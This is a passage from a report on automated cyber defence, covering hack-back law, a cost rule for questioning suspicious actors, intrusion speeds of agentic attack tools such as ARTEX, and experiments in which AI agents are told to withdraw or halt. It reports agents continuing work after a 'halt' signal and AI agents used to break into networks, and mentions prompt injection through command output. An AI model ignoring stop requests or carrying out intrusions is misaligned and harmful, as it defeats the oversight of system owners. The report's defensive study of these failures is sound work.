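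Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more cautious. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, opened the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with a maxim from the researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works. A defender also has to persuade colleagues to accept the risk of a change. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the two differences on which Chismon's argument rests:

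1. An attack gives a clear signal of success, for instance when malware contacts its operator, and automated tools work well with such signals. Defence often gives none.
2. A failed attack may simply fail, whereas a defender works on live systems, and a bad firewall rule can break the business it was meant to protect.

Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

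Krell disputes part of this, arguing that a careless attacking agent can leave evidence that gets its operator arrested, while an engineer whose defensive agent breaks the company's remote access faces an outage review. He is right that attackers can suffer for their mistakes, but the threat of arrest deters criminals less in countries that shelter them.

The NCSC's framework rates an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Heaton (2026) writes in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* that the safest place to start is with tools that advise a person, cover a limited set of systems and are easy to undo. Chismon doesn't rule out automation but, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, thinks defenders still lack a way to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. An AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation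 knows every route its clients use to connect, or take a program apart to establish every network call it could make. A defender with that proof could close an unused route without fear of cutting anyone off.

Microsoft's defender already isolates devices without asking, so Chismon's argument can't apply to every response. Pre-authorisation also addresses some of his concern about responsibility, because the owner accepts the risk when approving that class of response. But pre-authorisation doesn't supply the missing signal of success. If a defender suspends the service account and the copying stops, it still can't tell whether it stopped a thief or broke a backup without asking someone or investigating further.

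In 2026 guidance on AI agents, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) similarly tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted in ASIS International's *Agentic AI Safety Guidance*.

### The law on other people's systems

In the United States, the main obstacle to disabling an attacker's server is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the federal criminal code. It criminalises unauthorised access to computers, with no exception for a victim pursuing stolen data. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have created a limited exception, but neither passed. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) points out that a March 2026 White House strategy paper, with its promise to "unleash the private sector", could not amend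 the statute. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* gives examples of what the law has traditionally barred private companies from doing: flooding an attacker's servers, planting retaliatory malware and secretly entering an attacker's systems.

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gives vetted companies a way to do some of these things for the government. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme under two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Companies under contract may propose two kinds of operation against foreign criminal groups. Surveillance operations enter a system without permission to collect information. Effects operations manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. (Baldoni mentions only surveillance.) The main limits are:

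- The directors must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts.
- They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.
- A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it at once.
- The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

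The memorandum does not change section 1030. That section exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by law-enforcement agencies, and the memorandum describes the programme in nearly the same terms. A company in the programme is therefore exempt, if at all, because it acts for the government. Outside the programme, companies may take only the defensive measures that were already lawful.

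An automated defender gains little from this. It can't wait for two officials to approve an operation in writing while someone copies a database, and the memorandum doesn't let them approve a whole class of operations in advance. The public text doesn't require a warning to the target. A surveillance operation, by definition, tries to stay undetected, and the text doesn't settle whether a company should warn the target before an effects operation. Some of the procedures depend on a classified annex. Detailed operating rules were due within 60 days, by 11 October 2026.

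Lawyers also disagree about how well the programme protects its participants. Mondaq describes the memorandum as purporting to give immunity from federal prosecution, but finds no protection from civil claims. Snell & Wilmer's *White House Memorandum Establishes Framework for Private Sector Participation* treats immunity as an open question, which fits the published text better, since it contains no immunity clause. Lawfare adds that participants will have to deal with foreign hacking and surveillance laws, under which they could be prosecuted despite US approval.

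Japan has kept such powers within the state. In its 2022 security strategy, the government promised to penetrate and neutralise attackers' servers before a serious attack. In May 2025 parliament passed legislation that lets the police, and in graver cases the armed forces, do so. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, except in emergencies. The police may also order a server's administrator to deal with the threat, so the law provides for contact with the owner of a hijacked machine. The law gives private companies no power to break into anyone's systems.

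### Norms for governments

In *Active Cyber Defense*, Herpig (2023) proposes nine norms for governments that intrude on other systems for defence. He defines active cyber defence as technical measures that a government takes or orders against a specific, ongoing malicious operation. These measures range from making internet providers block traffic to taking over an attacker's control server and removing malware from victims' machines. The term has a different meaning in Britain, where, according to *UK Active Cyber Defence* (2019), it covers purely defensive work and excludes hacking back.

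Several of Herpig's norms restrict what a government targets and how. It should respond to an attack without seeking retribution, work mainly within its own jurisdiction, talk to allies before acting in theirs, and try to stay out of uninvolved countries. It should keep each measure as narrow as possible and avoid supply chains and critical infrastructure. Other norms cover preparation and accountability. A government should have a competent agency under central control, know the adversary's technology in detail, test its tools carefully, and ensure legal oversight and public explanation afterwards. Governments should also build confidence with one another and remember that their conduct shapes international law. Herpig wants them to treat intrusion as a last resort because each operation is expensive, likely to work only once, and unlikely to improve national security for long.

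The norms include talking to allies but no general duty to warn the attacker, though international law has its own rule on notice between states. The norms also allow little automation. Herpig repeats his earlier conclusion that nobody can "hard code" risk levels for these operations and that governments must decide case by case. If he is right, no owner could safely write a rule that lets a defender enter foreign systems by itself.

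### Should private companies act abroad?

Supporters mainly argue that private firms have the capacity to act, since they run much of the infrastructure that attackers use or target, employ many of the specialists and often see an attack first. Some firms already go beyond guarding their own networks. IR Global describes a new Google unit with a stated mandate to infiltrate and dismantle criminal infrastructure, and notes that Microsoft used civil lawsuits to take down the Rustock botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in 2011. In a lawsuit, a judge reviews the company's case against the target, which may be why this method has lasted. Microsoft still drew criticism in 2013, when its action against the Citadel botnet harmed innocent third parties.

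Opponents point out that a company may hit the wrong target. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* argues that attribution methods are still underdeveloped, and an attacker can make this worse by faking the source of an attack. AI agents add another difficulty. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million accounts. Even if a defender correctly identified a hostile agent there, it might not learn who ran it.

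Criminals and states can also be hard to separate. The memorandum presumes that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* gives the example of scam centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities say several politicians in the region have profited from them. A company that attacks such a centre as an ordinary criminal target could end up in a dispute with a government. IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026) warns that criminals or states might retaliate against participating companies, exposing their networks and customers. Steptoe also warns that offensive skills and tools refined under the programme could spread beyond it.

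The argument from capacity is strong for slow, planned operations against known groups, where officials have time to check the target and a judge may be able to review it. It is much weaker for a counter-attack in the first minutes of an intrusion, when attribution is least reliable. During those minutes, the defender can usually cut off the intruder by acting within its own network, without knowing who the intruder is.

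## When waiting for an answer is worth the risk

Asking a question gives a harmless actor the chance to explain itself but also gives a hostile actor more time. An owner can estimate beforehand which effect will be larger if someone puts rough figures on each possible mistake. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a defender can act at once, for instance by revoking the actor's credentials. Or it can ask a question, wait a fixed time, and act unless it gets an acceptable answer. The comparison needs seven quantities:

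- p, the probability that the actor is hostile
- F, the cost of acting against a harmless actor
- t, the number of minutes the defender waits
- H, the harm a hostile actor does in each of those minutes
- a, the chance that a harmless actor gives an acceptable answer in time
- b, the chance that a hostile actor does so
- M, the further loss if the defender accepts a hostile actor's answer and lets it carry on

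Assume that acting at once stops a hostile actor without loss. The only possible mistake is then to hit a harmless actor, so acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. A defender that asks first still hits the harmless actors that fail to answer. It also pays for the wait, and for any hostile actor that talks its way through:

cost of asking = (1 − p)(1 − a)F + p(Ht + bM)

Asking is therefore cheaper when

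(1 − p)aF > p(Ht + bM)

The left side is the expected saving from sparing harmless actors, and the right side is the expected loss to hostile ones.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a thief controls the service account that starts copying customer records at two in the morning, and that revoking a harmless program's credentials costs $50,000. Harmless actors give an acceptable answer 80% of the time and hostile ones 5% of the time. A thief does $2,000 of harm a minute during a five-minute wait, and another $400,000 if the defender accepts the thief's answer. On average, asking first saves 0.7 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $28,000 and loses 0.3 × ($10,000 + 0.05 × $400,000) = $9,000, so the defender should ask. The table changes only how fast the harm occurs and how the defender handles the wait.

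| Case | Saved by asking | Lost by asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 a minute, five minutes | $28,000 | $9,000 | Ask |
| $20,000 a minute, five minutes | $28,000 | $36,000 | Act at once |
| $20,000 a minute, five minutes, containment cuts the harm by 90% | $28,000 | $9,000, plus the cost of containment | Contain and ask, if containment costs under $19,000 in expectation |
| $20,000 a minute, thirty seconds | $28,000 | $9,000 | Ask |

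Containment here could mean suspending the session while the defender waits for an answer. When the thief does only $2,000 of harm a minute, containment lowers the expected loss from $9,000 to $6,300, so it is worth using only if it costs less than $2,700. Containment does not reduce M, because the defender lifts it after an acceptable answer.

A thirty-second deadline helps as much as the containment does, but only if 80% of harmless actors can still answer in time. Another organisation's AI agent might answer that quickly, but an engineer who has to get out of bed won't.

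With harm at $2,000 a minute, asking stops paying if any one of these changes while the others stay put:

- the wait grows beyond about 37 minutes
- hostile actors pass more than about 21% of the time
- harmless actors answer less than about 26% of the time
- the probability of hostility rises above about 57%

The 21% threshold for hostile actors matters most over the long run, because adversaries can learn what an acceptable answer looks like and forge it. The threshold for harmless actors explains why querying a faulty script wastes time, unless the defender asks the script's owner instead.

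The rule assumes that acting at once stops the intruder and that harm builds steadily, and both assumptions are doubtful. Acting at once often fails to stop an intruder completely, as when the attackers in Microsoft's encryption case came back through other stolen accounts. The defender then bears some of the loss either way, which weakens the case for acting at once. Real losses also tend to come in jumps. An owner can account for a jump by multiplying its size by the chance that it happens in a given minute. If an intruder has a 1% chance per minute of reaching the directory that holds every user's credentials, and losing the directory would cost $2 million, H is $20,000 even though most minutes pass without any loss.

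The defender can also leave the actor alone and keep logging. At $2,000 a minute, only logging costs $410,000 if the actor is hostile and nothing if it is harmless. Only logging is therefore the cheapest choice when the probability of hostility is below about 2.6%. Asking is cheapest from there up to 57%, and acting at once is cheapest above that. At $20,000 a minute, asking is cheapest only between 2.6% and 25%. With the hypothetical detector described earlier in the report, whose alarms were false about ten times in eleven, the probability of hostility is 9%, so asking is cheapest at either rate.

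### What silence is evidence of

Bayes' rule gives the weight of an unanswered query most simply in terms of odds:

odds of hostility after silence = odds before × (chance that a hostile actor is silent ÷ chance that a harmless actor is silent)

In the running example, 95% of hostile actors and 20% of harmless ones fail to give an acceptable answer, a ratio of 4.75. Such a failure therefore raises the odds of hostility from 3:7 to about 2:1, which means the probability rises from 30% to 67%. An acceptable answer instead lowers the probability from 30% to under 3%.

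Those figures apply once the deadline has passed. A few seconds of silence is much weaker evidence of hostility, because harmless actors need time to reply. Suppose 80% of harmless actors and 5% of hostile ones would eventually answer, and their response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two minutes, so many answers are quick and a few are slow.

| Silence so far | Probability that the actor is hostile |
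|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 31% |
| 2 minutes | 46% |
| 5 minutes | 61% |
| 20 minutes | 67% |

Most of the information arrives in the first five minutes, but harm continues at the same rate for as long as the defender waits. Under these assumptions, the least costly deadline is about six minutes when harm is $2,000 a minute and about 73 seconds when it is $20,000 a minute. At the higher rate, asking with a 73-second deadline saves roughly $2,700 compared with acting at once, but a five-minute wait would cost more than acting at once. An owner who finds that asking costs too much should therefore try a shorter deadline before deciding not to ask.

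An actor may be silent because the message never arrived, its controller is asleep, or it is an automated program that can't interpret messages. It may also be a thief with nothing useful to say. A delivery receipt helps establish whether the message arrived. The defender can also treat it as a kind of answer if the copying stops within seconds of the message.

Repeating an unanswered question adds less evidence than asking it the first time. If the defender treats two unanswered messages as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 4.75 twice and arrives at 91%. But a script that couldn't read the first message can't read the second either, and if all harmless silences happen for this kind of reason, the probability is still 67%. Trying a different channel, such as calling the account's owner, gives better evidence because it can fail for different reasons.

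The owner can measure how often harmless actors stay silent by sending the same query to accounts it knows to be harmless. The rate for hostile actors is much harder to measure because few of them are available for testing, and they may change their behaviour once they know about the query.

### Low base rates and sequential tests

When only 10 sessions in 100,000 are hostile, evidence must be about 10,000 times more likely to come from a hostile session than from a harmless one to bring the odds to even. Silence that is 4.75 times more likely from a hostile session would raise the probability from 0.01% to about 0.05%. A defender that questioned every session and took countermeasures against the silent ones would therefore mostly hit harmless programs. A query is useful only after other evidence has already made hostility much more likely.

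Defenders usually gather that evidence piece by piece. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop gathering it, in what he called the sequential probability ratio test. The defender keeps a running ratio, starting at 1. After each observation, it multiplies the ratio by the chance of seeing that observation from a hostile actor, divided by the chance of seeing it from a harmless one. If the ratio climbs past an upper limit, the defender concludes that the actor is hostile. If it falls past a lower limit, the defender concludes that the actor is harmless. In between, it keeps watching. For a tolerated false-alarm rate α and a tolerated miss rate β, the limits are approximately

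upper limit = (1 − β)/α, lower limit = β/(1 − α)

If the observations are independent and the defender knows their probabilities, no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average.

In 2004 Jaeyeon Jung, Vern Paxson and colleagues applied the test to port scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses to see which ones respond. A scanner is guessing, so most of its connections fail. Suppose harmless machines connect successfully 80% of the time and scanners 20% of the time. Each failed connection multiplies the ratio by 4. With both error rates set at 1%, the upper limit is 99, and four failures in a row pass it by raising the ratio to 256. The researchers found that four or five connection attempts were typically enough to detect a scanner in practice.

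An owner who wants to establish with a given probability that a session is hostile has to start the ratio from the prior odds, and because hostile sessions are so rare, this pushes the upper limit much higher. An intruder who knows the test can also hold the ratio down by mixing in successful connections. The test keeps the number of observations low but does not account for what the intruder does while it runs.

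### Intrusion response as optimal stopping

Optimal stopping accounts for that harm. In a stopping problem, someone watches a process and chooses when to step in, knowing that each further look brings information but also carries a penalty. Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, have applied the method to intrusions in a series of papers.

*Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) and *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) model a game in which the attacker picks when to begin an intrusion and the defender picks when to intervene, possibly more than once. The defender can't see whether an intrusion is under way. It sees only alerts, some of them set off by harmless users. It uses these to update its belief, which is the probability that an intrusion has begun.

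Hammar and Stadler proved that the best defensive strategies in this game have thresholds, meaning the defender should keep watching until its belief passes a certain level and then intervene. Software therefore has to search only for a few numbers instead of through every possible strategy. Their learning algorithm, which finds the thresholds by playing simulated attackers and defenders against each other, did better on this problem than an established method. They drew the simulation's statistics from an emulated network and tested the resulting strategies there, so the evidence is stronger than simulation alone but doesn't come from a company's live systems.

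Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), generalizes the game and connects it to real software through a digital twin, a working replica of the network. Formally, it is a zero-sum stochastic game with one-sided partial observability, which means that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains and that only the defender has incomplete information.

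The 57% and 25% limits in the running example are crude thresholds of the same kind, because they allow for only one question, while a defender in a stopping problem also considers what it might learn later. Cheaper responses need less certainty. If the only alternative is to leave the actor alone, a $50,000 response is justified at a probability of about 11%, and a $3,000 suspension at under 1%. So a defender can reasonably contain an actor on weak evidence and still wait for much stronger evidence before revoking anything.

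These models fit a thief better than a supplier's stray AI agent. The opponent in a zero-sum game tries to cause as much loss as possible, while a stray agent isn't trying to cause any and would often stop if asked. The models also address when to intervene and don't include a query. To add one, a researcher would have to model it as a separate move that takes time and returns an observation, and let a hostile player choose a false reply.

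### How fast intrusions run

The values of H and t should reflect how quickly real intruders work, and in late 2026 several governments warned that intruders had become faster. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian government networks, reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used programs that let language-model agents carry out stages of an intrusion. According to the alert, these programs rely on familiar techniques and weaknesses, but they let attackers work faster and against more targets. The alert gives no figures for how long the intrusions took.

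More precise figures exist for one of these programs, ARTEX. Its developer released it in July 2026. In October, after reports of abuse, the developer withdrew it and said it was meant for authorised security testing, but copies still circulate. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* summarises an FBI alert about ARTEX, and @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* describes an ARTEX campaign against companies in the United States and Europe. The table compares these figures with figures for intrusions more generally, which come from the security companies CrowdStrike (2026) and Elastic (cited in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*) and from a case Ankura (2026) recounts.

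| From | To | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First infection | Use of stolen credentials | 8 minutes on average | MeriTalk |
| First access | Data leaving the network | Under 4 minutes in one case | CrowdStrike |
| First access | Movement to other systems | 29 minutes on average in 2025, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| First stolen account | Deep access to systems | Usually about 4 hours, 15 minutes at the fastest | @IT |
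| Choice of target | Administrator-level access | Under 3 hours in some cases | NDTV Profit |
| First access | Broad compromise of a large cloud system | About 72 hours | Ankura |

The measurements start and end at different points, so they can't be combined into a single average. International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that the FBI's three-hour figure describes the fastest cases. CrowdStrike's average covers criminal intrusions in general. TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’* credits generative AI for the speed, but the average doesn't separate intrusions that used AI from those that didn't. CrowdStrike and Elastic also sell products to customers worried about fast attackers.

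Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) describes a separate CrowdStrike investigation of four groups that let AI agents make decisions and run commands between May and August 2026. One group paired a supervising agent with an executing agent and broke into at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina. CrowdStrike says such agents often reach their goal within an hour.

A defender most needs to know the time between its first alert and a serious loss. None of these figures measures that, but they give a sense of scale. Waiting five minutes for an answer takes up about 2% of a four-hour intrusion and a third of a fifteen-minute one. In the case where data began to leave within four minutes, the answer would have come too late unless the defender had contained the account first.

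In the ARTEX campaign, an agent made 27 requests in 23 seconds while working out what a stolen cloud account could do. At that rate, it would make about 350 more during a five-minute wait. Most would do little damage by themselves, but each could bring the agent closer to something valuable, so a steady H poorly describes this kind of actor.

Speed is weaker evidence of hostility than it appears. CISA advises organisations to watch for high-volume bursts of activity, and a burst suggests that no human is typing. But backups also run in bursts, a faulty script may do the same, and an authorised tester could be running ARTEX. A burst raises H, the harm per minute if the actor is hostile, more reliably than it raises p, the probability that the actor is hostile.

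Owners can lower H before any alarm goes off. The British NCSC's November 2026 guidance, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, recommends rate limits on accounts, access tokens and logged-in sessions. If a rate limit cut the harm from $20,000 a minute to $2,000, asking would be worth the risk for the defender in the example, even without containing anything. Good defences also slow agents down, though less predictably. Some of the agents that @IT describes failed because the stolen account lacked permission or protective software blocked their next move.

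### How long a person takes to approve

The evidence on human delay is thinner. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". That is an expert's impression, not an average. A draft briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drew on a meeting with more than 800 heads of security and lists approval chains that need human sign-off among the hardest gaps to close. Approval can't start until someone understands what is happening, and MeriTalk cites Elastic's finding that two-thirds of security operations centres lose a full day each week to combining data from separate tools.

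If the intruder in the running example does $2,000 of harm a minute, the expected loss from waiting Roth's hour is $42,000, so the defender should act without approval. Containment that cuts the harm by 90% lowers the expected loss to $9,600 and makes waiting worthwhile. At $20,000 a minute, the same containment doesn't justify waiting, because the contained intruder would do $36,000 of expected harm before the reviewer decided, and even a reviewer who never made a mistake would save only $35,000.

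CISA tells organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". The FBI's Countershift programme gives similar advice. A security executive quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) sums it up as deciding in advance who has the authority to act. Both approaches remove the hour of approval from the first response, although CISA's wording refers to people and doesn't mention software.

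A person with full authority may still not know what is safe to switch off. Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos, also quoted by Zurier, describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at two in the morning and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. That person has to estimate F under pressure, though the systems' owner could have estimated it months earlier. Many such utilities have nobody watching alerts overnight, so only software approved in advance to act could contain an intruder there within minutes.

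## Direct challenges, warnings and requests to leave

A defender can write to an actor over the connection the actor is already using, even when nobody is available to approve a response. The message can demand proof of identity or permission, warn of what will happen if the activity continues, or ask an automated agent to withdraw. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, built tools for sending such messages over three common kinds of connection and specified a format for a fourth, ordinary web traffic.

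| Connection | Where the message appears | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| SSH, for logging in to a remote server and running commands | A banner before login, or text added to a command's output | Programs that run a command without displaying the banner |
| PostgreSQL, a database | A notice before the first query or with a later one | Programs that discard notices |
| Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines | A warning attached to a request to change something | Actors that only read |
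| Web (HTTP) | An extra header in the response | Programs that look only at the page |

A useful message gives the actor a way to reply and a deadline. It should also include a case number, so that an engineer who later finds the message in the logs can look up what happened.

### Challenges that demand proof

The simplest challenge is a demand for fresh authentication. A service account, such as one that runs a billing backup, normally can't meet this demand because nobody is there to type in a code. Its owner can instead store a key in the hardware of the machine where the backup runs and have the defender demand a signature made with that key. A thief who uses the account's password from another machine would fail the challenge.

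The faulty script would pass because it really is the backup, and so would a thief who had taken over the backup machine. The defender therefore still has to compare the activity with what the owner has approved.

For another organisation's AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a signed identity. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out its draft protocol, which would let a defender challenge an unsigned request as follows:

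1. The server refuses the request and asks for a signature. It can include a nonce, a random value meant to be used once.
2. The agent repeats the request, signs it with a private key, and gives the web address where it publishes the matching public key.
3. The server fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone has authorised the request. Anyone can abandon one address and set up another. The signature therefore helps most when the owner already knows the address. If a supplier registered its agent's address when it signed the contract, the defender can connect the stray agent to the supplier within seconds. A valid signature from an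 unknown address gives the defender little more than a name to log or block.

The protocol's minimum requirements are too weak for a challenge. A signature only has to cover the site's name, so anyone who intercepts a signed request can reuse the signature for a different page on the same site until it expires. The recommended limit on a signature's lifetime is 24 hours. A defender should ask for a fresh nonce and for a signature that also covers the exact page and the type of request. The protocol works only for web traffic, so it would not help with an agent that logs in directly to a database.

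A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which an operator publishes its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A defender could use the file to notice that an agent declared as an invoice checker was downloading customer records, although the declared purpose is only the operator's claim.

An unsigned request is weak evidence of hostility for now, because both documents are still drafts. Singh (2026) also points out that current proposals assume each operator hosts its own key directory, although individuals run many of the agents in use.

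Security testers need a different kind of proof, because a tester may be using a stolen password deliberately. The company could give each tester a signing key valid for the length of the contract, and give the defender the matching public key with a list of permitted systems and dates. When the defender detects the tester, it sends a random value for the tester to sign. The tester should keep the key off the systems under test, where a real attacker might find it. If the signature is valid, the defender can record the countermeasures it would have taken and let the test continue. The challenge reveals to the tester that the defender has noticed, which makes the rest of the test less realistic.

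### Warnings to human intruders

Most of the evidence on warnings comes from experiments that criminologists ran between 2011 and 2016, before language-model agents existed. The intruders were people or simple scripts. The researchers placed honeypots on university networks and let intruders in after they had guessed enough passwords. Each honeypot randomly displayed either a message or nothing, and software recorded what the intruder did next.

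In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) tested a legal notice that prohibited unauthorised use, threatened civil and criminal penalties, and said that the system was monitored. Their first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and their second recorded 3,768 on 502. They found that the notice did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions, but intruders who saw it stayed for a shorter time. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes the effect on duration as small.

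A later experiment used a shorter message that began "This system is under continuous surveillance". START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015), a brief from a research consortium at the University of Maryland, reports results from 660 computers and 2,942 intrusions. Computers averaged 4.48 intrusions with the banner and 4.44 without it. Among intruders who stayed at least 50 seconds, those who saw the banner were 8% less likely to type any commands. Among those who returned after typing nothing on their first visit, 38% typed commands with the banner and 47% without it.

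These results are weaker than they look, because both groups formed after the banner had appeared. If the banner drove cautious intruders away within 50 seconds, those who remained would differ from the control group in ways that random assignment can't correct. CrimeSolutions reports that, across all first visits, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands. It rates warning banners "Ineffective" based on three experiments: this one, the first by Maimon and colleagues, and another in which a legal notice had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed file permissions.

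The wording of a warning may affect how intruders respond. *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages* (Jones, 2014) compared an appeal to the intruder's conscience, a legal warning and a vague threat. Only the appeal to conscience reduced the number of commands intruders typed. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) used the same data, from 295 honeypots at a Chinese university, to test whether threats made intruders check their surroundings sooner. Of 36 comparisons with the control group, one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Some intruders may have been unable to read the warnings.

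An experiment at another Chinese university had a more encouraging result. Intruders who saw a banner indicating that an administrator looked after the machine typed about 1.1 commands per internet address, compared with 1.7 in the control group, and were less likely to return. CrimeSolutions rates this approach "Promising", but the comparison involved only 40 computers, and the banner was one of four treatments.

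Smith (2017), in *Who Are You?*, tested something close to a defender's query. The study used 249 honeypots at an Israeli university and recorded about 60,000 sessions. Messages asked intruders "who are you?" and "Why are you here?", showed them a record of their recent activity, and told them to disconnect. The messages had no significant effect on how often intruders downloaded files, deleted them or shut down programs. Intruders who received the messages looked at the computer's command history in 8.3% of sessions, compared with 0.3% in the control group, perhaps to find out who was messaging them. The size of that effect is doubtful, because Smith also gives an overall rate for each command of under 33 per 10,000 sessions, far below 8.3%. Smith couldn't tell people from bots, and all the sessions came from only 1,429 addresses, so bots may have received many of the messages.

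A warning probably won't make a human intruder leave. However, intruders who ignored the messages in these experiments could usually carry on, often for 30 days. A defender can make the threat more credible by setting a deadline and suspending the account when it passes, but none of these experiments tested that. If a warning may prompt an intruder to look around, the defender should contain anything valuable before sending it. Plain warnings may not work much better on hostile software, since they performed poorly as a baseline in tests of AutoGuard, a tool for stopping malicious web agents.

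### Asking an AI agent to withdraw

Munirathinam proposes the Recuse Signal for agents that would leave if told they were unwelcome. It is modeled on robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should avoid, and compliance with either is voluntary. The signal consists of a fixed-format line that software can search for and an explanation in plain English. It can carry four instructions, which are "deny" (leave), "throttle" (slow down), "warn" (proceed with a notice to the operator) and "halt" (stop a task already under way).

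In the largest test of "deny", agents with working credentials connected over SSH for a harmless job, checking a server's free disk space. The login banner prohibited automated access. The table compares the results with separate trials in which an agent received "halt" partway through a longer check of the server's health.

| Model | Withdrew on "deny" | Stopped on "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
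| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

Llama has only three results for "deny" because it produced garbled output and never connected in its other 17 trials. The other four models withdrew in 82.5% of trials. Without a signal, agents completed the job in 98 of 100 trials, so the signal caused most of the withdrawals.

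In a smaller experiment, Munirathinam added a statement to the agent's instructions that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then withdrew in one of five trials, compared with all five without the statement. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time, as did Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its two trials. Claude Code's reasoning treated the server's notice as more authoritative than a claim in its instructions. GPT-4o may have behaved better here, since an agent with real permission should finish its work.

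The milder instructions, "throttle" and "warn", had very little effect. No agent withdrew in the 176 trials where it saw one of them, so the models did distinguish them from "deny". But "throttle" did not measurably change the number of commands, and no agent passed a "warn" notice on to its operator. A defender that wants an agent to slow down has to impose a rate limit itself.

The "halt" results matter more to a defender, because a defender usually notices an actor that is already working. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini completed their checks in every trial. They never mentioned the signal when it appeared in the output of a command. When it appeared as a message in the agent's conversation, they always mentioned it but still ran about two and a half more commands on average. A defender facing another organisation's agent can normally write only to the command output, since the controller's software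 manages the conversation. Gemini noticed the signal in command output in 19 of 20 trials and stopped in 16, so not all models fail this way. Gemini also did worst of the four models on "deny" and best on "halt", so a model's response to one signal is a poor guide to its response to the other.

One reason agents ignore text in command output may be that developers want them to. Attackers use the same channel for prompt injection, planting text that they want a language model to treat as an instruction. An agent trained to distrust such text may be safer from attackers but also less likely to obey a genuine request to stop. Munirathinam did not test this explanation.

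A controller can make stopping more reliable by adding an interceptor, a program that scans everything the agent's tools return and ends the run when it finds a "halt" line. In a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped the agent in all 120 trials. Without it, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of which were Gemini's. An owner can install an interceptor on its own agents but has to rely on its suppliers to install them on theirs.

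The tasks were short and read-only, and the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may respond differently. Munirathinam measured compliance only over SSH. The database notice arrived correctly in a test, but nobody checked whether an agent would obey it.

### What an actor's reaction shows

The Recuse Signal can be useful even if every hostile actor ignores it. When harmless agents leave, the defender no longer has to decide whether to act against them, and hostile actors make up a larger share of those that remain. The more often harmless agents comply, the larger that share becomes, as in the earlier calculation about silence. If a harmless agent runs on a model that never stops for "halt", its failure to stop is no evidence of hostility. Munirathinam's trials give a rough idea of these compliance rates because the agents in them were doing harmless work.

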